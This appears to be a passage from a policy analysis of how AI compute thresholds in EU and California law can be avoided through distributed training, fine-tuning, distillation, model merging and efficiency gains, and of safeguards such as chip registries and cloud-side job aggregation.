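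The developer would also get less for the money. If Epoch AI's estimate of the loss applies, matching the quality of an ordinary run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at ten sites, or about 50,000 chips. The law would count the larger figure. Unlike splitting an order into parcels, which leaves the value of the goods unchanged, splitting a training run raises the number of operations needed for the same model and so moves an honest developer further above the threshold.

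### How much a hidden run would cost

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates what a developer would pay to keep every site within the computing power of 16 H100 chips. This limit comes from a proposed treaty that would require registration of anything larger, and is the strictest that Rahman found in the literature. The estimates assume that the sites have ordinary internet connections and that the developer has two years.

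Rahman's targets are for effective compute, which is the compute left after losses from spreading the work over many sites. Dividing a target by the estimated efficiency gives the number of operations the chips perform. The last column gives the compute that would produce an equally good model at one site.

| Effective compute (FLOP) | Sites | Hardware cost | Operations performed | Equivalent run at one site |
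|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Rahman concludes that distributed training can exceed every existing threshold and that present safeguards are inadequate. The table supports the first claim, but its last column suggests that evasion is poor value. The $31 million run performs 2.7 times as many operations as the EU threshold, but its model is only as good as one the developer could have trained at a single site with 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. The $3.8 billion run produces a model that would normally take about a fifth of the compute in California's threshold.

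Rahman warns that the last column may be too harsh. It penalises training a small model on a lot of text, which many developers do deliberately because small models are cheaper to run. The losses would also be lower if the sites were larger. The treaty is only a proposal, so a developer trying to escape today's laws would have no reason to keep to 16 chips per site.

Other assumptions favour the developer. Rahman supposes that enough fresh text is available, which at the largest scale means tens of trillions of tokens, more than developers have so far collected from the open web. The two-year limit is also generous. It comes from a formula for the longest run worth starting:

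T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three rates are the yearly improvements in hardware and software and the yearly growth in spending. When they are high, a developer who starts later with better chips soon overtakes one who started early. At today's rates, the formula gives about four and a half months. Rahman gets two years by assuming that a treaty has slowed all three rates. A developer would need more than five times as many chips to perform the same number of operations in four and a half months as in two years.

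The figures also extrapolate far beyond the evidence. Rahman fitted the main efficiency estimates to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, but the largest projections involve up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B provided one check at a larger size, and its results were better than the simulation had assumed. The lower rows of the table are therefore fairly believable, but the $3.8 billion row is a rough guess.

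### The safeguards Rahman recommends

Rahman's recommendations rely on the fact that a training run spread over many sites takes more resources than an equivalent run at one site. At ordinary internet speeds, the hardware costs about three times as much, and the developer has to buy, house and repair it at many addresses.

A registry of AI chips would record who owns them and when they change hands. Ideally, the chips would also prove where they are by answering signals from known locations. Rahman rates this as highly effective against companies and other private groups, and moderately effective against states. Its main weakness is that chips already in use lack the location feature, and it could not be added to most of them.

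Whistleblower programmes could start sooner because they need no new hardware. Running thousands of sites requires a large staff, and any employee could report the operation. Rahman bases the idea on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's scheme, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty. Such a scheme is far less useful against a foreign government, whose employees may have no safe way to report.

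Rahman would also change the proposed treaty's registration rule to count a site's memory as well as its speed, with a limit of 1,280 GB. Memory determines how large a model a site can hold. Rahman estimates that this would raise the cost of a hidden model at 10²⁵ FLOP by about half and require roughly five times as many sites for the same quality.

Inspectors could follow up any suspicion at short notice, and finding one site might expose the rest. Nuclear arms control offers a precedent, as the United States and Russia inspected each other's facilities 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. Ordinary financial investigators could help too, because few private buyers can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on chips without attracting attention.

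The list omits two other ideas. Capping internet speeds would make distributed training much more expensive, but would also slow everyone else's connections. Asking internet providers to look for training traffic would probably fail, because most traffic is encrypted and the training traffic can be less than a household connection carries.

### Whether cloud companies could spot a split run

A developer who rents chips has less privacy than one who buys them. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a method that cloud companies could use without reading a customer's code or data.

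The first stage classifies each job separately. A job counts as training if its total operations, speed and bandwidth between servers are all high, and as possible training if any one of them is. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a single-job threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, so that parts of a larger run are still detected.

The second stage adds together the jobs that a customer runs one after another, and those that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If the sum passes the legal threshold, someone inspects. In the example with ten cloud companies, each job is ten times over the first level and the jobs exchange updates, so the method would add them together, for a total of 10²⁶.

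This is an aggregation rule, and regulators applying it would have evidence that customs officers lacked. The parts of a training run have to exchange data for as long as the run lasts, which is evidence that they belong together, whereas nothing connects parcels from the same order while they are in transit.

Seferis and Fist make five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training.
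- They can record each job's hardware, duration and network traffic.
- They check who their customers are.
- They share reports on large jobs with each other or with a regulator.
- A developer wants to finish within about 18 months.

The second assumption is the safest. Ansari considers it possible to use billing and hardware records today, although each company's records cover only its own customers. Software has also recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy in tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to mislead it, and it is less accurate when a run spans several companies.

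The fourth assumption is the weakest. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that such reporting only partly exists and that the main obstacle is political, because the United States, the EU and China would have to cooperate. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, work on identity checks and monitoring is moving too slowly to deal with the risk. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the UK all rely on developers' own compute figures and have no independent technical way to check them.

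Although few companies can host an entire frontier training run, many more can host a small part of one. A sharing scheme limited to the ten largest cloud companies could therefore miss a run split among smaller providers, which is the kind it was meant to catch.

Seferis and Fist note that their method would fail on training that needs almost no exchange of data. They considered a thousandfold reduction still easy to detect, and the experiments they cite had cut communication by a factor of about 500. Covenant-72B has since cut it by a factor of about 4,400, because its participants exchanged results only every 30 steps and each exchange was at least 146 times smaller than usual. That still left roughly 2 GB per participant in each round, so the method has lost some of its margin but has not reached the point where it would fail.

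Rahman's low opinion of traffic monitoring is compatible with this proposal. An internet provider sees encrypted data among millions of other connections, while a cloud company knows which customers have rented thousands of chips and can compare their traffic with what those chips are doing. The proposal wouldn't help against developers who own their hardware, for whom Rahman's registry and whistleblowers would matter more.

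### Dean Ball's argument against thresholds

In the autumn of 2024, the policy writer Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that distributed training could undermine compute thresholds. He considered rules that would make data centres check the identity of customers who use more than a set amount of compute. Anyone who wanted to avoid the check would then know exactly how much they could use at each facility. Ball added that progress in distributed training was likely because almost everyone in AI, from large companies to universities, would benefit from it.

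Ball acknowledged in 2024 that it was unclear whether a run could span data centres with different owners or mix different types of chip, and did not expect leading companies to hide their runs. Since then, Covenant-72B was trained on hardware from dozens of independent participants, and Pluralis-8B on many kinds of chip. Both are small, but they show that such runs can work, which supports Ball's argument.

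The argument is strongest against the rules Ball had in mind, which count one customer's use of one facility. Like the EU's €150 limit per consignment, those rules can be avoided by splitting. The argument is weaker against a threshold for the whole model, because a developer who splits a run still has to report it.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* argues that new methods change where a developer can use compute but don't reduce how much a strong model needs, so the companies with the most chips should stay ahead. A run at 10²⁶ FLOP still takes tens of thousands of chips, and the people who sell, install and power them would know about it.

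The EU and California still allow models above their thresholds, and California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Rahman. Few companies would spend billions of dollars on a worse model to escape some extra testing and reporting. Rahman agrees that the extra cost makes evasion unattractive for now, but expects the temptation to grow if regulation becomes a real obstacle. A ban on large training runs, like the one in the proposed treaty, would create a much stronger motive to evade than a duty to report.

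The reply is less convincing at the EU's threshold than at California's. Rahman puts the cost of a hidden run at 10²⁵ FLOP at $31 million, less than a hundredth of the cost at 10²⁶. Many companies could afford that, and 34 small sites would need far fewer staff than 4,706 sites, so there would be fewer potential whistleblowers.

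## When several models should count as one

A training run spread over many sites still produces one model. But developers often work in stages that each produce a model, so the law needs a rule for which stages' compute to add together.

A customs officer who knows which parcels belong together can add up their values, so three $800 parcels of shoes count as $2,400. Compute is harder to add up because a model built from two others may be much less capable than one trained from scratch with their combined compute. Leaving out the earlier models' compute can let a powerful model fall below the threshold, but counting all of it can put a weak model above it.

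*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, by Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, examines techniques that developers could use to exploit this. When it was written, the main American threshold was in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. Later rules have settled some of the questions the paper raised.

### Fine-tuning by the original developer

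Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that fine-tuning a model typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used to train the original. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

A little fine-tuning can still make a large difference. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a school mathematics test rose from 45 to 68 percent after extra training that used about 2 percent as much compute as the original training.

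Pistillo and Villalobos tried to find the point at which fine-tuning becomes retraining in disguise. They used a published scaling law to calculate how much extra compute would cut a model's prediction error by 2 percent, the smallest improvement they considered statistically significant:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

The answer is 14.4 percent more compute, which they rounded up to 15 percent. They proposed that the United States count fine-tuning only when it exceeds that share, to spare people who make routine adaptations. But their calculation concerns average prediction error, and the mathematics example shows that a particular skill can improve greatly with far less additional compute.

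California's SB 53 is stricter because it counts all fine-tuning, with no minimum share. If a developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and fine-tunes it with another 10²⁵, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁶ and the law applies. Under the 15 percent rule, the fine-tuning would not count because it is only 10.5 percent of the first run, and the model would stay below California's threshold.

The European Commission treats everything the original developer does after the start of the main pre-training run, including work by others on its behalf, as work on the same model. A developer therefore cannot restart the compute count by releasing an update under a new name. The AI Office's April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), would have treated a developer's modification of its own model as a separate model if it used more than about 3 × 10²⁴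 FLOP and significantly changed the systemic risk. The Commission dropped this idea, according to Orrick's comparison of the two versions, *EU Commission* (2025).

### The one-third test for other companies

The Commission uses a different rule when an independent company modifies somebody else's model. As a guide, that company becomes the provider of a new model, with its own legal duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission expects a change of that size to significantly alter what the model can do or the risks it poses.

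The test is relative because training on the same amount of text takes more compute for a larger model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a fixed limit instead. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

This table applies the EU test to four cases. They involve two original models, one just below the EU threshold and one the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

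| Original model (FLOP) | Modification (FLOP) | Share of original | Combined total (FLOP) | Is the modifier a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁴ | 22% | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 9 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁴ | 44% | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes, and the total is above the threshold |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 26% | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 39% | 5.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes, of a model with presumed systemic risk |

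In the first row, the combined compute is above 10²⁵ FLOP, but neither company has to assess the model's systemic risks, because the original developer stayed below the threshold and the modifier stayed below one-third. The AI Office's draft would have covered this case by adding the two amounts if the modifier knew, or should have known, the original total. The final rules for modifiers do not add the two amounts.

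The gap is narrow for a single modification. Adding a third to a model's training compute can take the total past 10²⁵ FLOP only if the original used more than 7.5 × 10²⁴, and the new total can never exceed about 1.33 × 10²⁵. The Commission can also designate such a model individually.

A more serious weakness is that a large change in capability may not need a third of the original compute. DeepSeek spent about 20 percent of the compute for R1, its reasoning model, on later training and 80 percent on pre-training, according to Erben and colleagues. The later training was therefore about a quarter of the pre-training:

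20 / 80 = 25%

If an outside company had turned the pre-trained model into R1, the company would not have become a provider under the one-third test, but its work would have counted under the 15 percent rule.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", which is usually larger. The outputs can be finished text or the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word. The student benefits from the teacher's training without repeating it, so it can be more capable than expected for the compute used to train it.

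Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing models in this way can cut the compute needed for a given capability by up to a factor of ten. Some of their evidence does not support a saving that large. TinyBERT, for example, is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, but a smaller model is not necessarily as good. When they plot students against ordinary models of equal performance, the best students needed 60 percent less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. With a related technique called kickstarting, a student in one experiment matched a conventionally trained system in about a tenth of the steps and eventually scored 42 percent higher.

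One proposed remedy is for the law to cover every student model whose teacher model is above the compute threshold. Another is to set a threshold ten times lower for models that reuse other models.

The European Commission's guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teacher model, but include the compute the teacher uses to generate training data, unless the data are publicly accessible.

Another part of the guidelines complicates this exclusion by treating all of a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model. The Commission mentions distillation as one of the techniques that blur the boundary between models. The guidelines do not clearly settle whether a student trained by the teacher's own developer is legally the same model or a new one. If it is the same model, the teacher's duties would apply to it regardless of its own compute. If it is new, the compute used to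 train the teacher does not count. The exclusion is easier to apply when an unrelated company trains the student.

SB 53's definitions do not mention distillation. They count compute from the original training run and from any changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A student model trained from scratch has its own original run, so on a literal reading its teacher's compute does not count. New York has dropped its own provision on distilled models.

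### A teacher and student in numbers

Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a student with 5 × 10²⁴. The student's own training is half the EU threshold and a twentieth of California's. Adding the teacher's training gives a very different answer:

2 × 10²⁶ + 5 × 10²⁴ = 2.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The total is now more than 20 times the EU threshold and twice California's.

The Commission's treatment of synthetic data can produce a figure in between. If the teacher has 1 trillion parameters and generates 3 trillion tokens for the student, at two operations per parameter for each token, the generation takes:

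2 × 10¹² × 3 × 10¹² = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This raises the student's total to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the EU threshold. The total includes discarded samples, so it stays the same even if the developer discards two-thirds of the generated text.

| How the law counts the student | Total (FLOP) | EU threshold | California's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own training | 5 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |
| Its own training and private synthetic data | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
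| Its own training and the teacher's | 2.05 × 10²⁶ | Above | Above |
| Its own training, with thresholds ten times lower | 5 × 10²⁴ | Above | Below |

The two remedies from Pistillo and Villalobos would give different results in California. One would cover the student because of its teacher, while the other would reduce the threshold to 10²⁵, which would still be too high to cover the student.

None of these totals measures the student's capability. If distillation saves 60 percent of the compute, the student is about as good as an ordinary model trained with 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it reduces the compute tenfold, the equivalent is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Counting only the student's own training understates its capability, but adding all of the teacher's training overstates it by a factor of 4 to 16.

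### Synthetic data and hidden teachers

Erben and colleagues recommended not counting the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data. They argued that other developers could train on the same data and that an auditor would struggle to tell which parts of a dataset came from a model. They would count the compute used to generate data that depend on the current state of the model being trained.

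Leaving out the compute used to generate training data would miss most of the compute in some projects. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, learned from games against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations and training on it took 10¹¹, so generation accounted for more than 99 percent of the total.

Developers could use the Commission's exception for public data to lower the count. In the example, publishing the 3 trillion tokens would cut the student's total from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP without changing the student. The Commission made the exception because developers may be unable to distinguish such data from other public text. But publishing would give competitors the same training material, so few companies are likely to do it just to avoid the threshold.

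Pistillo and Villalobos also describe an "incognito" teacher, which a developer trains above the threshold but never releases, so the public sees only the student. California partly closes this loophole by covering developers as soon as they start training a frontier model. Large developers must also normally send the state, every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use, according to the statute's text in *California SB 53* (2025) from AGORA, an archive of AI laws. These rules cover the teacher, but a student below the threshold still needs no public report.

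In the EU, the main duties depend on whether a model is placed on the market. The Commission counts a model used internally as placed on the market if it is essential for providing a product or service to others. A teacher model that produces the training data for a commercial student model might qualify, but the Commission's guidelines do not discuss that case.

### Merging and expanding models

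Merging combines the parameters of models with the same design into one new model, often by averaging. If a parameter is 0.40 in one model and 0.60 in another, averaging sets it to 0.50. Merging takes very little computation and can combine skills that the models learned separately, but the gain in capability is usually smaller than one would expect from the added compute.

The Commission counts the compute behind all the merged weights. Take a base model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, from which a developer makes three specialised copies with another 2 × 10²⁴ each. Erben and colleagues would count the shared base once:

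6 × 10²⁴ + 3 × (2 × 10²⁴) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Each copy used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, but the merged model is above it. Adding the three copies' full totals would give 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which counts the base model's compute three times.

The answer is less clear when a hobbyist merges two public models that different companies trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each. Together, the two models took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which suggests that the merged model has systemic risk. But the hobbyist used almost no compute, so the one-third test suggests that the hobbyist is not a provider. The guidelines do not explain how the two rules fit together.

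Developers can also combine existing models into a larger one. If a single model starts from ten models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP each, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, giving a starting total of 10²⁵. They acknowledge that this could let a developer hide compute in the other nine. The Commission includes the compute used to train existing weights, which would bring the starting total to 10²⁶.

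In model expansion, a developer adds untrained parameters to a finished model and continues training. Pistillo and Villalobos cite compute savings of 20 to 76 percent compared with training the larger model from scratch. The Commission's approach requires the developer to count the first model's compute, but it does not adjust for the savings. An expanded model trained with a total of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP stays below the threshold even if it performs like a model trained from scratch with twice as much.

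SB 53 does not mention merging or expansion, though either could be a "material modification" of an earlier model. It also does not specify whether merging one model into another adds the second model's training compute to the total.

### Products that route questions among models

Some products contain several models and a router that sends each question to one of them. A company could train one model for programming, another for medicine and a third for law, each with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Users would see one assistant, but its models would have taken a total of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

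Erben and colleagues would not add these compute totals together, because routing does not change any model's parameters. They argue that if none of the models has high-impact capabilities, the combination probably doesn't either. This argument is convincing when the router picks one model, because the product can then answer no better than that model. It is less convincing when several models answer and the product selects the best response, or when the models check each other's work.

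The EU's threshold applies to each model, and the Commission's guidelines have no rule for adding up the compute of separate models in a product. The result could be different under California's SB 53, which defines an AI model broadly as an "engineered or machine-based system" that generates outputs from inputs. An assistant built from several models is arguably one such system, but no court has considered this.

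A mixture-of-experts model sends each piece of text through only some of its parts, but the developer normally trains those parts together and counts them as one model. A developer could stay below the compute threshold by training separate models instead. Each model would then have to learn grammar and general knowledge for itself, leaving less of its compute for its speciality.

### Affiliated and successive companies

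SB 53 adds together the revenue of affiliated companies, but not their compute. *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, by the law firm Steptoe, suggests that affiliates could include major investors, but a minority investor without control would fall outside the statutory definition.

The law defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and a sister company continues the training with another 6 × 10²⁵. The total, 1.2 × 10²⁶, meets the threshold. Read literally, the definition covers neither subsidiary, because each used less than the threshold. A court could still decide that the parent company trained the model through both of them.

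That argument does not apply when the companies are independent. If one company publishes a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and an unrelated company adds 4 × 10²⁵, the result could be a frontier model even though neither company is a frontier developer. The rules in New York and Illinois for groups acting in concert would help only if the two companies had planned the work together.

The EU's rules work better when developers plan to divide the work. A company that has others develop a model and markets it under its own name is the provider, so the Commission can count all the work done on its behalf. In a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator.

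Unplanned sequences remain a problem in the EU. Imagine that three companies in turn each add a quarter to the compute of the model they receive, starting from 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP:

9 × 10²⁴ × 1.25³ ≈ 1.76 × 10²⁵ FLOP

No company adds more than a third to the compute of the model it received. But the last company adds 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 39 percent of the compute used for the first model. Whether that company becomes a provider therefore depends on which model counts as the "original", and the guidelines do not address repeated modifications.

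### The case against broad aggregation

Counting all earlier compute would close these gaps, but it would also bring in many small firms. A company that fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B with 10²¹ FLOP contributes less than 0.003 percent of the total compute, but the total is almost four times the EU threshold. The company would then have to assess systemic risks that come almost entirely from Meta's work.

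The one-third test protects such companies. A company modifying that Llama model would have to use about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to become a provider, which would cost roughly $13 million at Pistillo and Villalobos's estimate of $100 million for 10²⁶ FLOP. The European Commission expects most fine-tuning to remain exempt. Even a company that exceeds the one-third threshold with an ordinary model only has to document its own changes.

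Distillation rules could affect small teams more than fine-tuning rules do. A team of six, for example, developed Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from OpenAI's models. Pistillo and Villalobos argued that their lower thresholds would be manageable because fewer than 40 organisations had trained models above 10²⁴ FLOP by the end of 2024. But they noted that these techniques are cheap enough for that number to grow.

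Downstream developers may also be unable to calculate the total compute. A company that fine-tunes a closed model through its owner's website may not know the model's number of parameters or training tokens. A company that buys synthetic data may not know which model produced it. That model may itself have been trained on another model's output, and a full count would require tracing the whole chain.

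Under the European Commission's normal test, a modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's compute. If the modifier cannot know or estimate that figure, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. This fallback can be much stricter. If the original model used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a modifier who knows the total may use up to 10²⁶ FLOP, 30 times the limit for one who doesn't. Modifiers therefore have a reason to ask for the figure, but the original developer may refuse to give it.

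Full aggregation would also count the same work repeatedly. If 100 companies each distilled a student from a teacher trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the students' combined totals would include 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP of teacher training, 100 times the amount actually used. Regulators would have 100 more models to examine, many of them far less capable than the teacher.

These objections are much weaker when the same company trains both teacher and student. It knows both compute totals, and a company that can afford a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP is not a small firm.

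## More capability below a fixed compute line

A law can correctly count the compute used at every stage of a model's development and still miss many of the most capable models. The threshold is a fixed number of operations, while developers keep finding ways to get more capability from each operation. This can happen even if developers don't split up their training or try to avoid the law.

### Anthropic's disclosure

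The clearest evidence came in December 2026 from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added on X that people often overestimate the compute behind these models and that many used far less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports both statements.

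California, New York and Illinois all set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that, as of October 2025, outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded that figure, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. It expected other major companies to follow soon. A year later, Anthropic was advancing the frontier with several models that had not exceeded the threshold.

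Anthropic's total seems close to the one California's SB 53 uses. backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that McCandlish had confirmed the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. The European Commission's total could be higher because it also includes computation used to generate private training data.

In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and that several versions of the smaller Opus used less. If so, Anthropic is a frontier developer under SB 53, because one model above the threshold is enough. But those Opus versions would not be frontier models, so the law would not require Anthropic to publish a report when it released one. The law would not cover a company that trained only models below the threshold.

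Nesov had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the Opus 4 models. If they were below 10²⁶, that guess was at least three times too high. Outsiders can evidently be badly wrong about which companies a compute threshold covers.

Anthropic had been asking for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June 2026, so it had a reason to publicise these figures. The figures are still credible, because the company knows its own totals and gains no exemption by announcing them. Kaplan's forecast is less certain. According to 凤凰网, he thinks a developer that puts no limit on the pace of its research might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in any one training run.

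Frontier models would still be expensive to develop. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because companies need it for experiments as well as for the final run. Suppose a company runs ten experiments of 10²⁵ FLOP each to find a better training method, then trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵. The project has used 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the model's total is 5 × 10²⁵ if none of the experimental models went into it. A poorer competitor could not have paid for the experiments, but it could use their results once the method became public.

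### A capability that needs a tenth of the compute after 15 months

Algorithmic efficiency improves when developers find better designs, choose better training text or waste fewer operations. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell roughly sixfold a year. Different models are often evaluated on different tests, so the researchers used the overlaps between tests to place models on one scale of capability before comparing how much compute developers needed at different times.

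If a capability needs C operations today, then after t years at that rate it needs:

C / 6ᵗ

For the requirement to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, 6ᵗ must equal 10:

t = log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months

California's governor signed SB 53, which sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, in late September 2025. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a capability that needed 10²⁶ FLOP then would need only about 10²⁵, the EU's threshold, around the start of 2027.

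The result depends heavily on the rate. An earlier study also led by Ho, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. This table applies both rates to a capability that initially needs 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Time since the capability first needed 10²⁶ FLOP | Compute needed if it falls sixfold a year | Compute needed if it halves every eight months |
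|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 15 months | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 years | 4.6 × 10²³ | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |

At the slower rate, the tenfold fall takes about 27 months instead of 15. At either rate, the compute needed for the capability falls below the EU's threshold within three years.

The calculation also assumes that new methods help small training runs as much as large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many help small runs less. In its invented example, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. If the benefit grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would become about 3.1 times as efficient. A developer who trains with a tenth of the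 compute therefore keeps most of the benefit, while one with a thousandth loses much more of it.

Efficiency gains have also made some people doubt treaties that would limit AI by monitoring large groups of chips. The LessWrong post raised the concern that unmonitored groups might soon be large enough to train dangerous models. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, an equally good model would still take 10²⁶ FLOP. Both numbers are guesses, but the reply is sound, because a regulator can know that a requirement is falling without knowing when it will pass a particular threshold.

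A fixed compute threshold exempts more capable models each year, whereas inflation means that a fixed customs limit exempts slightly fewer goods. The change is also far faster for compute. American prices rose by less than two-thirds in the 23 years when the customs limit was $200, while the estimate by Ho and colleagues implies a sixfold change in one year.

### Reinforcement learning

Much of the recent progress has come from the later stages of training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on a capability index combining many tests grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before. The acceleration began in April 2024 and roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning.

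In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, and a grader, such as a program that checks whether code runs correctly, scores each attempt. The developer then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers measure the result of pre-training by the model's prediction error, or loss, where lower is better.

Kaplan used OpenAI and Anthropic models to show that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model whose pre-training loss has hardly changed. The scores in this table come from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, as 凤凰网 reports them. OpenAI and Anthropic measured loss on different texts, so losses can be compared only between models from the same company.

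| Model | Company | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Kaplan was arguing against a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies set limits based on loss. A compute threshold does better here because the compute totals in the EU and California include reinforcement learning.

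To see how much it adds, suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters on each token. The developer gives it a million problems and has it attempt each one 64 times, writing 10,000 tokens per attempt. That makes 6.4 × 10¹¹ tokens. Writing them takes two operations per parameter for each token, and training on all of them takes six:

2 × 10¹¹ × 6.4 × 10¹¹ ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP

6 × 10¹¹ × 6.4 × 10¹¹ ≈ 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP

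The total is about 5.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or 5 percent of the EU's threshold.

Even if a threshold counts training done after pre-training, more capable models can stay below it when that training adds more capability per operation than pre-training does. DeepSeek's later training for R1 used only about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. If a developer started with a model at 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and added the same share, the total would be 8.75 × 10²⁴, still below the EU's threshold. The new model could reason through problems that the old one could not, yet its developer would have no duty to notify the Commission.

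### Computation at the time of use

A finished model can also give better answers if it uses more computation on each one. It can write a long chain of reasoning, check its own result, or try the problem many times and submit the best attempt. None of this changes the parameters, so neither the EU nor California includes it in the training total.

A model that uses 100 billion parameters on each token needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations to write one token. The cost of an answer depends on how many tokens it writes:

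| How the model answers | Tokens written | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 500 | 10¹⁴ |
| After long reasoning | 50,000 | 10¹⁶ |
| By choosing the best of 100 long attempts | 5 million | 10¹⁸ |

The last method uses 10,000 times as much computation as the first, but the model's training compute is the same in all three rows. Even 10¹⁸ operations are only a ten-millionth of the EU's threshold. But a billion answers after long reasoning, spread across many users, take 10²⁵ operations in total, as much as training a model at the threshold.

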